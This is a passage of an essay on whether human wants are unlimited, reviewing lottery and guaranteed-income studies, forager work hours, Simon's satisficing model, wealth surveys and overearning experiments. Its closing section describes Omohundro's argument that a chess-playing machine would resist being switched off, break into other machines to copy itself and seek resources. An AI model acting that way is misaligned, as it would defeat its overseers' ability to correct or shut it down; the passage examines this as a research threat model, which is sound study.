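Lottery winners may be unusual people, and a lump-sum prize is an unusual kind of income. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, report on a trial in which 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. In the 2024 results, people with the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others, and their incomes apart from the payments were about $1,500 a year lower, a drop of about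 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. Of all their uses of time, leisure increased the most.

This response is smaller than that of the American lottery winners, but the payments were due to end after three years, and someone who quits a job may not be able to get it back. The recipients were also fairly poor and probably had more urgent uses for money than the average lottery winner.

None of these windfalls shows that people had enough money. The American winners spent more than half of each extra dollar, so they evidently still had things they wanted to buy, but they also used some of the money to work less.

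### Shorter hours over 150 years

Wages have risen enormously since the nineteenth century, a lasting change of the kind for which the income effect should be strongest. In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart and Krusell (2020) found that hours of work in a range of countries have fallen by slightly less than half a percent a year, which adds up to a fall of about half over 150 years. The United States after the Second World War is an exception, with no overall fall in hours.

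Boppart and Krusell show that people with unchanging tastes for goods and leisure could have produced this decline. The income effect of higher wages only has to be slightly stronger than the substitution effect. If wages grow by 2% a year and hours fall by 0.45% a year, income still grows by about 1.5% a year. Like the worker in the example, these people take only part of the benefit of higher wages as free time.

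Laws, unions and changes in the kind of work people do may account for part of the decline. A model with stable tastes can fit the data without being the only explanation. But the decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always use better opportunities to get as much money as they can.

### Having enough for today

Even a driver who does stop at $200 a day still has unmet wants. He comes back the next day for another $200, and if he works 250 days a year he makes $50,000 every year until he retires. His target limits how fast he acquires money, but not the total. So if Camerer and his co-authors had been right about taxi drivers, we would have a reason to doubt that people pursue money consistently, since the driver accepts $800 when he could have had $820 for the same hours. We would still have little reason to doubt that wants are never fully met.

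People who work less because they value their free time aren't necessarily making a mistake. At a wage of 4, the worker in the example could have 96 units of goods by working around the clock, but he stops at 32. He still wants more goods, but not enough to give up more free time for them, so the premise about cost fails in his case. The evidence from lotteries and the long decline in hours is much stronger than the evidence for daily targets, so the value people place on free time is the more serious limit on the resource argument as applied to people.

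A defender of the argument could reply that time is a resource too, and that a lottery winner who works less is acquiring more of it. This is partly fair, and Arrow and Debreu's theory would describe the case the same way. But nobody can have more than twenty-four hours in a day, and taking the afternoon off doesn't deprive anyone else of time. If staying at home counts as acquiring resources, the argument no longer predicts that agents will accumulate things.

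The desire for leisure also limits earning only for those who have to do the work themselves. The taxi driver gives up an hour of his evening for each extra $20, but someone who owns fifty cabs and leases them out can make money while he sleeps, so wanting an evening at home gives him no reason to stop at any particular amount. The same is true of an agent that doesn't get tired and has no other use for its time.

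## Foragers who stop when they have enough

In a foreword to Marshall Sahlins's *Stone Age Economics*, the anthropologist David Graeber compared taxi drivers with hunter-gatherers and other people through most of history. He thought they all stopped work once they had enough, whether that was a daily target or a decent living. Farber's records show that Graeber was wrong about the drivers. Foragers, who live mostly on wild plants and animals, fit his view better, though the evidence about them is harder to interpret than Sahlins suggested.

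### Wanting little

In *The Original Affluent Society*, the first chapter of *Stone Age Economics*, Sahlins called a society affluent if its people can easily satisfy all their material wants. They can do this by producing a lot or by wanting little, which he called the Zen road. Economists usually consider only the first route because they assume that wants are great or even infinite. Sahlins thought that hunter-gatherers had taken the second route.

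Sahlins starts from the same idea of scarcity as Robbins. Scarcity, he wrote, "is a relation between means and ends", so a bow and arrow may be enough for someone whose only end is to stay healthy. Wicksteed's milk became scarcer because the household suddenly needed more of it. Sahlins applied the same reasoning in reverse to people who own almost nothing and have a use for little more. Robbins had allowed that there might be creatures with ends so limited that every good would be free to them, and Sahlins believed he had found people who came close.

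The best evidence that foragers stop when they have enough concerns tools and household goods. Sahlins quoted the ethnographer Lorna Marshall, who lived among the !Kung of the Kalahari and reported that they had "a kind of material plenty", since they made what they needed from wood, reeds, bone and grass that anyone could take. Martin Gusinde described the Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego dragging new belongings, which they could easily replace, through the mud and leaving them to children and dogs.

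Sahlins objected to describing such people as restrained. He thought hunters had never developed the desire for more, unlike a monk, who gives up things he would like to have. If he was right, the premise that wants are never fully met is false for them, at least for goods of this kind. Marshall made an exception for food and water, of which the !Kung had barely enough.

### Fifteen hours a week

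Sahlins therefore needed separate evidence about food, and he relied most on the work of Richard Lee. For four weeks in July and August 1964, Lee kept a diary of one dry-season !Kung camp in the Dobe area of Botswana. The camp had 41 people in all, though usually about 30 were there at once.

Lee counted the days on which each adult went out to hunt or gather. The weekly average ranged from 1.2 to 3.2 days. He left out the lowest week because he had given the camp food on two days of it, which brought the overall average to 2.5 days a week. A working day lasted about six hours, so each adult spent about 15 hours a week getting food. About a third of the people in the camp, mostly the young and the old, did none of this work.

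The foragers Lee studied seem to have eaten adequately. He estimated that in the third year of a drought, the camp's food supplied 2,140 calories per person per day, and that people of their size and habits needed 1,975. A woman could gather enough in one day to feed her family for three days, and a man might hunt hard for a week and then not hunt at all for two or three weeks.

Sahlins found similar reports from elsewhere. In 1948 an expedition to Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, timed the work of two small camps, one for fourteen days and the other for seven. Adults spent four or five hours a day getting and preparing food, including time spent repairing weapons. James Woodburn estimated, very roughly by his own account, that the Hadza of East Africa spent less than two hours a day getting food. The Hadza had farmers for neighbours but until recently had refused to farm, mainly because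 they thought it was too much work.

### What counts as work

Lee's 15 hours leave out cooking and toolmaking, as Sahlins acknowledged. They also leave out cracking nuts, fetching water and collecting firewood, and Lee wrote that such chores took a woman one to three hours on each day she stayed in camp. A blog copy of a Wikipedia article, *original affluent society (Marshall Sahlins, 1966)* (2022), gives Lee's totals with food processing and cooking included as 44.5 hours a week for men and 40.1 for women. Those totals are close to the hours of a full-time job, but they include cooking, which people with full-time jobs usually have to do in addition to their paid work.

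Researchers have since measured work in more places and over longer periods. *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* (Bhui, Chudek and Henrich, 2019) combined time-use records from eight small-scale societies, not all of them foragers, with figures from industrialized countries. Men who did no commercial work averaged about 45 hours a week, and men who did only commercial work about 55. Women worked nearly 55 hours either way. Bhui says in an MIT Sloan summary that even the least commercial people generally work harder than Sahlins claimed, and that some influential earlier studies left out household labour and food processing.

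Comparisons like this can't show whether markets or farming cause people to work more, because the societies differ in many other ways. Dyble, Thorley and colleagues (2019) avoided part of this problem in *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time among Agta* by studying a single people, the Agta of the northern Philippines. Some Agta communities only forage, while others also grow rice. According to the press release quoted by the blog New Savanna (2019), the researchers recorded what 359 people in ten communities were doing at regular intervals between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. The Boar (2019), a student newspaper, reports that those who mainly foraged worked an estimated 20 hours or so a week, and those who mainly farmed about 30. The change affected women most, because farming took them out of the camp.

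| People | What counted as work | Hours a week per adult |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza | Getting food | Under 14 |
| !Kung | Getting food | About 15 |
| Arnhem Land camps | Getting and preparing food, repairing weapons | 28 to 35 |
| !Kung | Getting, processing and cooking food | 44.5 (men), 40.1 (women) |
| Agta who mainly forage | Work outside the camp | About 20 |
| Agta who mainly farm | Work outside the camp | About 30 |
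| Small-scale societies, no commercial work | All work, including household work | About 45 (men), 55 (women) |

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of work. Foragers spend two or three hours a day getting food, but if we include the other work needed before they can eat it, they work about as long as other people. Sahlins was probably right that farming takes more time than foraging, at least for the Agta, but he was wrong to suggest that foragers have little to do.

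In *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"*, Kaplan (2000) also asked how well foragers eat. Marshall described the !Kung as thin but not emaciated. Sahlins quoted a seventeenth-century missionary, Paul Le Jeune, who went hungry with the Montagnais of eastern Canada, and admitted that many foraging peoples killed infants and old people who could not keep up when the camp moved. The demographer Nancy Howell found that about a fifth of !Kung babies died in their first year.

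Foragers may have few *material* wants, but they have many other wants. A mother who loses a baby has an unmet end, however little she cares about pots and blankets. Still, more of what foragers had would often not have helped. Another basket of nuts could not save a child dying of an infection, and the family had no way to turn the nuts into medicine.

It is also uncertain how much these people can tell us about prehistory. Sahlins pointed out that modern foragers mostly live on land that nobody else wanted, and that colonists may have destroyed ceremonies that once gave foragers more reasons to work. Abigail Page, one of Dyble's co-authors, gives a similar warning in ZME Science. But the resource argument is about agents in general, so a few clear cases of people who stop when they could get more would count against it, whether or not their ancestors lived the same way.

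### Food left on the ground

Lee wrote that millions of mangetti nuts, the main food of the Dobe !Kung, rotted each year because nobody picked them. In Arnhem Land, the nutritionist Margaret McArthur thought the camps could have gathered more food on every day she recorded. She suggested people decide how much is enough, "and when that is collected they stop". Sahlins found the same habit among farmers. The 145 people of a Kuikuru village in Brazil lived off about 950 acres, although they had enough land within reach to feed 2,041.

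McArthur's second explanation was that people weigh the benefit of more food against the effort of collecting it. They might like more but don't think it worth the work, whereas in the first explanation they have no use for more. The hours that Lee left out support the second explanation, because after collecting nuts, people still have to carry them home, crack them and cook them.

Keeping things can be even harder than getting them. Marshall wrote that each !Kung woman had a dozen or more ostrich eggshells for carrying water, as many as she could carry. The !Kung could always use more shells for beads and trade. When the traveller Laurens van der Post wanted to give his hosts in the Kalahari parting presents, he could think of hardly anything that would not make their lives harder, because they would have to carry it.

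Stored food has the same disadvantage, and it may also spoil. Sahlins explained that a camp soon uses up the food nearby, so its members must walk further each day or move. A large store forces them to carry it or stay beside it while the hunting gets worse.

Foragers who collect a surplus may also have to give most of it away. Lee observed that foragers regard storing food as hoarding. A hunter who builds up a supply must share it or lose his neighbours' respect, and if he shares it, some of them may stay in camp and live on it.

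Suppose a hunter can spend tomorrow resting or getting another 20 kilograms of meat, and he values a day's rest as much as 5 kilograms. Half the meat will spoil before anyone can eat it, and he has to share the other half equally among five households, including his own.

| Circumstances | Meat his household eats | His choice |
|---|---|---|
| Half spoils, five households share | 2 kg | Rest |
| He can dry all of it, five households share | 4 kg | Rest |
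| Half spoils, he keeps the rest | 10 kg | Hunt |
| He can dry all of it and keep it | 20 kg | Hunt |

His appetite and his liking for rest are the same in every row. An observer who saw him only in the first would probably conclude that he wanted little. (The example leaves out whatever he gains by sharing. If his neighbours will feed him next month when he catches nothing, he is in effect saving meat with them, and hunting is more attractive than the table suggests.)

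Money avoids all these problems, since coins are light, don't rot, and are easy to hide from relatives. Most of the foragers Sahlins described had no such general means of exchange, so they could not trade surplus meat for something they would want next year. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence that human wants are finite. It is better evidence that people stop acquiring when possessions are hard to keep and hard to exchange, which weakens the third and fourth premises of the resource argument as applied to them. We can't expect the same problems to stop an agent that has a warehouse and a bank account.

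Sahlins was describing an attitude as well as a practical burden. During a famine, Le Jeune urged the Montagnais to save some of their beaver meat, and they laughed and said they would have another feast tomorrow. Le Jeune added that they more often caught only "cold and wind". They may have been sharing out of duty, or they may simply have been too confident. In either case, they did not keep a reserve, though one would have been valuable to them.

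### Formal and substantive

As a graduate student, Sahlins had attended the New York seminars of Karl Polanyi, the historian who objected to Robbins's idea of scarcity. Polanyi distinguished two meanings of "economic". In the *substantive* sense, a society's economy is the way its members get food, shelter and whatever else they live on. In the *formal* sense, which is Robbins's definition, people act economically when they choose how to use scarce means.

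A chess player with one minute left on the clock is economizing in the formal sense, but she isn't producing anything anyone can live on. A hunter who gives his wife's parents the portion of meat that custom requires is taking part in his camp's substantive economy, although he may not be choosing anything. Polanyi argued that the two senses coincide only in market societies, where people must buy what they live on and every purchase uses money they could have spent on something else. He thought economists who applied the formal sense everywhere were mistaking a feature of market societies for human nature.

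His opponents among anthropologists called themselves *formalists*. As Graeber describes their view, people everywhere have scarce resources of some kind and must decide how to use them. On this view, leisure, prestige and sharing are ends like any others. A man who sleeps after lunch has chosen rest over more nuts, and one who gives away his meat has chosen his neighbours' respect over a full stomach.

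Sahlins himself supplied a good example for the formalists. The Murngin of eastern Arnhem Land had no more trouble feeding themselves than other foragers, but a visitor reported that only very young children were idle there. The Murngin worked hard because they exchanged goods in elaborate ceremonies, in which craftsmanship and trade brought prestige. People with simple tools and enough to eat can evidently have open-ended goals.

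However, the formalist can give this reply whatever a person does. If a man gathers nuts, the formalist can say that he wanted nuts, and if he lies in the shade, that he wanted shade. Herbert Simon, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics, observed that rational behaviour in the economists' usual sense depends on the actor "in only a single respect - his goals", with the environment determining the rest. So if an anthropologist infers someone's goals from his actions and then explains the actions by those goals, no observation could show the explanation to be wrong.

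The theory becomes testable again if its users fix the ends first and then change the circumstances. For example, a !Kung woman who keeps a dozen eggshells could be given a donkey. She should soon own more eggshells if she kept only a dozen because she couldn't carry more, but the donkey should make no difference if a dozen is all she wants.

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but some foragers have lived in conditions that roughly match it. On the northwest coast of North America, people caught large runs of salmon, dried the fish and spent the winter in permanent villages. Their chiefs accumulated a great deal, partly to give it away at feasts and outdo their rivals. This fits the view that other foragers had few possessions because they moved often and their food spoiled, but it doesn't prove it, since life in large villages may also have given people new things to want.

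The formalists were therefore right that resting can be an economic choice. But we can't predict from this whether people will gather nuts or sleep, so their point supports the resource argument no more than Robbins's neutrality about ends did.

### An animal that stops looking

Polanyi doubted that choice among scarce means describes everyone, but Simon doubted only that people maximize when they choose. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wanted to replace the "economic man" who knows nearly everything relevant, has a stable ranking of outcomes and can calculate which action will get him the best one. His alternative was *satisficing*, which means taking the first option one finds that is good enough.

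A year later, in "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment", he described a simple animal that survives this way. It moves through a maze of branching paths where small heaps of food are scattered at random.

1. From each point, *d* paths lead onward, and a fraction *p* of the points have food.
2. The animal can see *v* moves ahead, and it starves if it goes more than *H* moves without eating.
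3. When it is hungry and sees no food, it takes any path. When it sees food, it goes straight there and eats.
4. After eating, it rests or wanders until it is hungry again.

Food at the edge of the animal's sight takes *v* moves to reach, so it has *H* − *v* moves in which to find some. Each move brings about *d*ᵛ new points into view. Before it is too late, it can therefore inspect *N* = (*H* − *v*) × *d*ᵛ points, and the chance that none of them has food is

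(1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose only one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each point, and the animal can see three moves ahead and last 103 moves between meals. It sees 1,000 new points with each move, so it will usually see food within about ten moves. Over 100 moves it can inspect 100,000 points, so its chance of starving before the next meal is about 1 in 22,000. The table shows what happens if one of these assumptions changes.

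| Change | Points it can inspect | Chance of starving before the next meal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Sees only two moves ahead | 10,100 | 36% |
| Can last 203 moves between meals | 200,000 | 1 in 490 million |
| Will eat from only one heap in ten | 100,000 | 37% |

The animal doesn't compare these chances. In his autobiography, *Models of my life*, Simon says his model covered many needs and wants, each of which the creature meets "at a satisfactory level" without extraordinary powers of calculation. It can eat when hungry and drink when thirsty, and it has time for both because each search is short. It never has to decide how much water a meal is worth, so it doesn't need a utility function.

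Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, notes that Simon himself saw a similarity to the robots of the neurophysiologist Grey Walter. Walter built small wheeled machines that went back to their hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. A designer can therefore build in the tendency to stop at enough, even in a machine that doesn't get tired or have other people to please.

The animal looks for food only when it is hungry. Giving it a utility of 1 when it has eaten and 0 when it hasn't would fit the fact that it stops after a meal, but it doesn't act like an agent maximizing its *chance* of eating next time. It doesn't stay within sight of food when it is full, as such an agent would. Nor does it accept a larger stomach or a hidden store when it could get one without giving anything up, which a maximizer would do because 1 in 490 million is a smaller risk than 1 in 22,000.

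How well that rule works depends partly on how long the animal needs to survive. A risk of 1 in 22,000 is negligible for one meal, but over 10,000 meals the animal has more than a one-in-three chance of starving. Doubling its endurance would cut that total risk to about 1 in 50,000. An agent that wants to survive for a very long time therefore has a much stronger reason to build up reserves, even if it never needs more than one meal at a time.

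Reserves and better faculties also have disadvantages, which Simon's formula leaves out. In *How smart should a forager be?*, Bhat and Redner (2022) modelled a forager that uses more energy at each step the more intelligent it is. It lived longest with intermediate intelligence, because a very intelligent forager used so much energy while searching that, like an unintelligent one, it was likely to starve.

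The last row of the table shows the effect of a change in what the animal wants. The maze contains as much food as before, but an animal that will eat from only one kind of heap in ten is in serious danger. Simon wrote a short story, "The Apple", about a similar change. Hugo lives alone in a castle with endless rooms, a few of which have a meal laid out. He spends about three hours a day looking for food, two eating and ten wandering and daydreaming, and owns little besides a comb, a razor and a Bible. One day he walks past a table with rye bread because he has imagined the smell of a French loaf. Later he begins to want ripe olives too, and his searches get longer.

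Marshall expected the !Kung to want more as they saw more of what Europeans had. Simon's theory allows for this. He suggested that people's standard for what is good enough rises when they easily find what they are looking for and falls when they can't. Such an agent stops searching whenever it has enough, but if its searches keep succeeding, the amount it counts as enough may grow each year.

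## How much people say they want and how much they pile up

If a person's idea of enough rises with every success, they can stop work each evening and still pile up a fortune over a lifetime. We can't tell from people's earnings whether that rise has a limit, because most people would never come near it. Two psychologists therefore asked people to imagine they could have any life they liked.

### A lottery for an ideal life

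Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, surveyed 7,860 people. They asked each person to picture an "absolutely ideal life", realistic or not, and to choose an imaginary lottery based on how much money they wanted in that life. The prizes rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion. The top prize would have made its winner the richest person in the world at the time.

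Every lottery offered the same chance of winning, so nobody had to choose a smaller prize to get better odds. In *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, Bain (2022) explains that people might otherwise have thought about the long hours, risky investments or crimes needed to get a large sum. The design therefore tests only the resource argument's premise that wants are never fully met, and not its premise about what it takes to get resources.

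In a survey run in two rounds, people could choose a prize of up to $100 billion. Anyone who could always use more money should have chosen the full amount. Between 8% and 39% of the people in each country did. Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life* reports that 32% of Americans and 8% of Chinese participants chose it in one round, and 39% of Indonesians and 8% of Russians did in the other. In 86% of the countries a majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia a majority chose $1 million or less.

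The people who chose the top prize tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. Gender, education and socioeconomic status made little difference. The choice was also more common in countries where people accept inequality more readily and put the group ahead of the individual. Indonesia fits that pattern, but few people in China had unlimited wants even though the country is high on both measures, according to the University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (2022).

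People who chose $100 billion were more likely than others to say they would use the money to help people, although they didn't rank helping others any higher among their values. A generous person has the best reason to take the top prize. The cook who wants to feed every hungry child could spend all of it, whereas it is hard to think what one household would do with its second billion. The question was about an ideal life, and people could decide for themselves what that included, so those who chose $10 million may have been thinking only of their own lives.

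### Would they turn down more?

A person who needs only $1 million would lose nothing by choosing $100 billion and leaving the rest in the bank. Someone who chooses the smaller prize may not care which they get and may just be naming the sum the question asked for. Or they may expect a huge fortune to harm them, for example by attracting thieves and relatives asking for money.

If the answers are sincere, these people have a satiation point either way. But the indifferent person would still accept a second million if offered it, and the survey had no question about that. Respondents also gave up nothing by answering modestly, and they may like to think of themselves as modest.

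The sums are modest for a billionaire but large for most people. Quartz repeats the study's calculation that $1 million gives a 38-year-old who will live to 78 about $25,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million gives $250,000 a year, far more than most people will ever earn in a year. Until people have that much, they are in the same position as the housekeeper with a budget of 5, and they have no reason to stop seeking more money even though their wants are limited.

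Limited wants of this size would not end scarcity either. According to the University of Exeter's release, the richest person's fortune, then over $200 billion, could pay for the ideal lives of more than 200,000 people. That assumes $1 million each; at $10 million each, it would pay for only about 20,000. Giving $1 million to everyone on Earth would cost around $8,000 trillion, many times the world's total wealth. Arrow and Debreu needed to assume only that nobody can reach a satiation point with the economy's present resources, and the survey gives almost no reason to doubt that. But it is strong evidence against the textbook claim that everyone's wants are unlimited.

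### Do wants grow with income?

People who have never had $10 million may misjudge what they would want if they had it. In his article on whether modern economics is built on a lie, Bain reports that economists who responded to the survey made a similar objection. They cited research by the economist Richard Easterlin and his colleagues, who used American surveys from 1975 to 1991. These American surveys listed ten desirable goods, such as a vacation home, a second car and travel, and asked people which they had and which they wanted.

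Easterlin concluded that people's wants rise as fast as their possessions, so on average they always want about two more goods than they have. A woman with three of the goods would want five. She could easily satisfy those wants, but once she had five she would want seven.

Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reexamined the same surveys. They objected that the earlier papers analysed selected groups, such as people of certain ages in a particular year, and sometimes used education as a stand-in for income even though participants had reported their incomes. When they included all 11,865 respondents, about a third had no unmet wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unmet wants on average.

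A list of ten goods makes this result more likely. Someone who owns nine of them can want only one more, and someone who owns all ten will appear satisfied even if she wants something that isn't on the list. When journal reviewers complained that the list was too short, Bain called it a double standard, because Easterlin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same list. That is a fair criticism of anyone who still relies on Easterlin's result, but the list is too short to show either that wants are endless or that they end.

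The same surveys asked people whether they wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average, and only about half wanted either. These questions avoid the problem with the list, since money can buy goods that aren't on it. But both are about large amounts, and a schoolteacher who doesn't want a lot of money may still be keen on a small raise.

The share of people who wanted wealth grew between the 1970s and the 1990s. Bain links this to the economic policies of the Reagan years, when people had fewer public services and had to rely more on themselves. The timing alone is weak evidence for that explanation, but the change suggests that people's wants depend on their circumstances.

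In the lottery survey, people in richer countries did not tend to choose larger prizes, even though we would expect them to if wants grew in step with income. The tenfold gaps between prizes could hide a moderate difference, though, since a person who wanted $8 million and another who wanted $16 million might both choose $10 million. A better test would ask the same people again as they grew richer.

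### Happiness at higher incomes

Psychologists have also compared how happy people are at different incomes. If happiness stopped rising above a certain income, more money would no longer serve one of the most common ends people have.

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey in the United States. According to *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness*, they found that people with incomes above about $75,000 a year were in no better mood from day to day, although they rated their lives as a whole higher.

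Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, found no such plateau. He used over a million reports from Americans about how they felt at that moment, on a scale from very bad to very good. Happiness rose in proportion to the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it. Each doubling of income, whether from $50,000 to $100,000 or from $100,000 to $200,000, therefore went with the same improvement, while an extra $1,000 went with only about a tenth as much improvement at $500,000 as at $50,000.

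The two sides then worked together on *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), which reanalysed Killingsworth's data and found that happiness plateaued only among the least happy 20% of people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, that group's happiness stopped rising at an income of $100,000, while happiness rose steadily with income for people in the middle and rose faster above $100,000 than below it for the happiest.

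Killingsworth and colleagues traced the plateau that Kahneman and Deaton reported in 2010 to a ceiling effect. The 2010 study relied on yes-or-no questions about feelings, which most people with comfortable incomes answer favourably. Such questions can identify unhappy people but can't distinguish happy people from very happy ones.

Even the smaller plateau is doubtful. In *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, Arslan (2024) points out that the joint paper took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study and fitted a separate line on each side of it. The two lines didn't have to meet, and for the unhappiest 15% they imply a jump in happiness at exactly $100,000. When Arslan let the data determine the shape, a curve did not fit clearly better than a straight line. If there is a plateau, it may begin only above $200,000, where the data are sparse.

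Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective well‐being and income*, found no plateau in much broader comparisons, between rich and poor countries and between rich and poor people within a country. Well-being rose roughly with the logarithm of income throughout. ZME Science's *Money does buy happiness* reports that Killingsworth has since found that people with a median net worth of between $3 million and $7.9 million were significantly more satisfied with their lives than people with six-figure incomes.

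These findings are compatible with a limit at $10 million, because the typical person in Killingsworth's wealthy groups had less than that. They are harder to reconcile with a limit at $1 million, so people who chose that prize may have underestimated how much they would benefit from having more. But happy people may also be better at getting rich, and we can't separate that from the effect of money on happiness by comparing people at a single moment.

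A logarithm has no upper limit, so if the pattern held at every income, happiness would rise without limit as income grew. But like the student who stopped at 31 hours, such a person would eventually gain more happiness from spending time on other things than from earning more money.

### More chocolate than anyone could eat

People may also keep earning when they have no use for what they earn. This is hard to show in ordinary life, because someone who works long hours may be saving for retirement, an emergency or her heirs. Hsee, Zhang and colleagues removed those reasons in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Overearning* (2013). Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes the procedure.

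1. Each participant sat at a computer and listened to pleasant piano music. Pressing a button interrupted it with an unpleasant noise, rather like sawing wood.
2. High earners received a chocolate for every 20 presses, and low earners received one for every 120.
3. Afterwards, participants could eat the chocolates they had earned but could not take any away. They knew this before they started.

High earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. The researchers described the procedure to a separate group and asked how many chocolates they would need to feel satisfied. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*, the most common answer was four. The table compares what participants did with what they would have done by stopping at four.

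| Group | Chocolates earned | Presses (approximate) | Presses needed for four chocolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| High earners | 10.7 | 214 | 80 |
| Low earners | 2.5 | 300 | 480 |

If participants had worked toward a fixed target, like the imaginary taxi driver who stops at $200, the low-earning group would have pressed the button six times as often as the high-earning group. The actual difference was much smaller. Hsee and his colleagues concluded that people worked until they felt tired rather than until they had enough, and called this *mindless accumulation*.

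Participants who weren't sure how hungry they would be might earn one or two extra chocolates, but hardly six. They might also have grown bored with the piano. To check whether participants enjoyed the work, the researchers ran a version that gave a chocolate for every ten noises, and told some participants after their twelfth chocolate that they could earn no more. These participants could still listen to the noise, but they listened to less of it than people without a limit and were happier.

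In another version the rewards were jokes, and participants had to get through all the jokes they had earned in three minutes. The ideal number averaged 6.6, which allows about 27 seconds for each. Participants earned 11.3 and had only 16 seconds for each, so here the extra jokes made the others less enjoyable. But people whom the researchers first asked to think about how many jokes they wanted earned 6.9 and reported being happier.

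A miser values the hoard itself, so such a simple question would not change his behaviour. These participants seem to have kept pursuing a means after it stopped serving any end, without noticing. Their behaviour looks like the resource-seeking that the argument predicts, but none of their goals explains why they accumulated the last few chocolates.

Another research team found overearning again in two laboratory studies, reported in *When enough is not enough* (2020). In the first, with 153 people, those who scored higher on a measure of greed overearned more. A follow-up survey suggested that they cared more about pursuing wealth, not that they minded the work less. In the second, 133 of the 185 participants returned for another session, where they overearned less but didn't stop entirely. New York's taxi drivers also improved with practice, so part of the effect may be due to inexperience.

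Hsee claims only that the results might apply directly to real life. Someone who works an unnecessary decade loses far more than the few minutes of piano music given up by someone who earns too many chocolates, and has much longer to notice. On the other hand, money is easier to justify earning than chocolate, because almost anyone can think of a use for it.

### Why the rich keep saving

Unlike uneaten chocolate, which goes to waste, an unspent fortune may still benefit its owner. She may be keeping it in case of illness or a bad year, to leave to her children, or to be richer than her neighbours, or she may simply like having it.

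Saving for emergencies explains a comfortable family's wealth better than a billionaire's, because few emergencies cost a billion. The wish to leave money to heirs has no such limit, since a parent can always hope to provide for one more generation. We could partly test this motive by checking whether rich people without heirs save less.

Saving for status is open-ended in another way. Suppose two neighbours each want to own £10,000 more than the other. Either could be satisfied with a finite sum, but they can't both be satisfied at once, so whenever one gets ahead, the other has a reason to save more. Both might keep saving without limit, although neither has any use for an unlimited amount.

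Researchers have used this kind of comparison to explain the *Easterlin paradox*. Happier Lives Institute's *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* quotes Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor, who define it as the finding that richer people and countries are happier at any given time, but over the long run the growth rates of happiness and income "are not significantly related". *Economic development and emotional well-being* discusses one explanation, that people judge their income by their position in society, which doesn't improve when everyone gets richer together. But the rising wants Easterlin describes would produce the same pattern, so the paradox is only weak evidence that people care about status.

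Caring about status doesn't always make people work harder. In an experiment for a dissertation at the University of Nottingham, Maus (2024) found that participants were less satisfied with their earnings when a peer earned more, but put in no more effort. People might still work harder in a real career, where they have years to catch up and their neighbours can see the result.

To find out whether people want wealth for itself, Gechert and Siebert (2019), in *Preferences over Wealth*, gave 180 German students a spending task. The students received an income averaging 100 units in each of 20 rounds, and half of them also began with 1,000 units. They earned real money for every unit they spent, but the payment per unit fell by 1%, 5% or 20% from each round to the next. Spreading their spending out brought no reward, so the best plan was to spend everything immediately.

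About half the students did that. Those who saved a noticeable amount held about 111 units on average, slightly more than one round's income, and gave up about 4.5% of their possible earnings by doing so. They saved less when saving was more expensive, holding about 41 units when the payment fell by 20% a round and 152 when it fell by 1%. Students who started rich and students who started with nothing moved towards holding similar amounts, and almost all of them spent what was left in the final round.

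Gechert and Siebert interpret this as a preference for having wealth, but note that people saving for emergencies would behave in much the same way. A reserve was useless in the experiment, but the students may have brought the habit of keeping one from ordinary life, where it is sensible. Whatever their motive, the students wanted a limited amount and stopped saving when they had it.

The very rich may be different. Gechert and Siebert cite a 1998 model by the economist Christopher Carroll, in which the very rich save because wealth gives them satisfaction directly. A simple example shows how the same tastes can lead poorer people to spend everything and richer people to save most of what they have. Suppose that a man who spends £*c* million over his life and keeps £*s* million has a utility of

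ln *c* + 3 ln(10 + *s*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The marginal value of spending is 1/*c*, and that of keeping money is 3/(10 + *s*). With less than about £3.3 million, he does best to spend all of it. Above that, he keeps three-quarters of each extra pound.

| Fortune (£ million) | Spent | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 50 | 15 | 35 | 70% |
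| 250 | 65 | 185 | 74% |

The numbers would be the same if the second part of the formula stood for his children's comfort, his rank among other rich men or his pleasure in having the money. So we can't tell from his fortune whether he wants money as a means, as in the resource argument, or for itself, as a miser does.

People therefore depart from the economic picture in both directions. Many say a finite sum would give them everything they want, while others keep earning things they can't use. We can't tell these people apart by how much they accumulate. Someone who would be content with $1 million may work as hard for her first $100,000 as someone who wants $100 billion. A man with £185 million in the bank may be providing for his grandchildren, or he may never have asked what the money is for.

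## Omohundro's chess robot and the economics behind it

The designer of a machine can, at least in principle, write down its purpose, whereas we can't tell from a man's fortune what he wants the money for. Steve Omohundro, whose company was developing software that could redesign itself, argued that almost any purpose would lead a powerful enough machine to seek resources. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the text of a September 2007 lecture, he considered a chess program whose utility is the total number of games it wins.

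The chess program can't win any more games once someone switches it off, so it will try to stay on. In a lecture the following year, Omohundro made the program a robot and added that it would try to break into other machines and copy itself. "You're building a chess machine," he told the 2007 audience, and "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship", because it would also look for resources beyond the Earth, where most matter and energy are.

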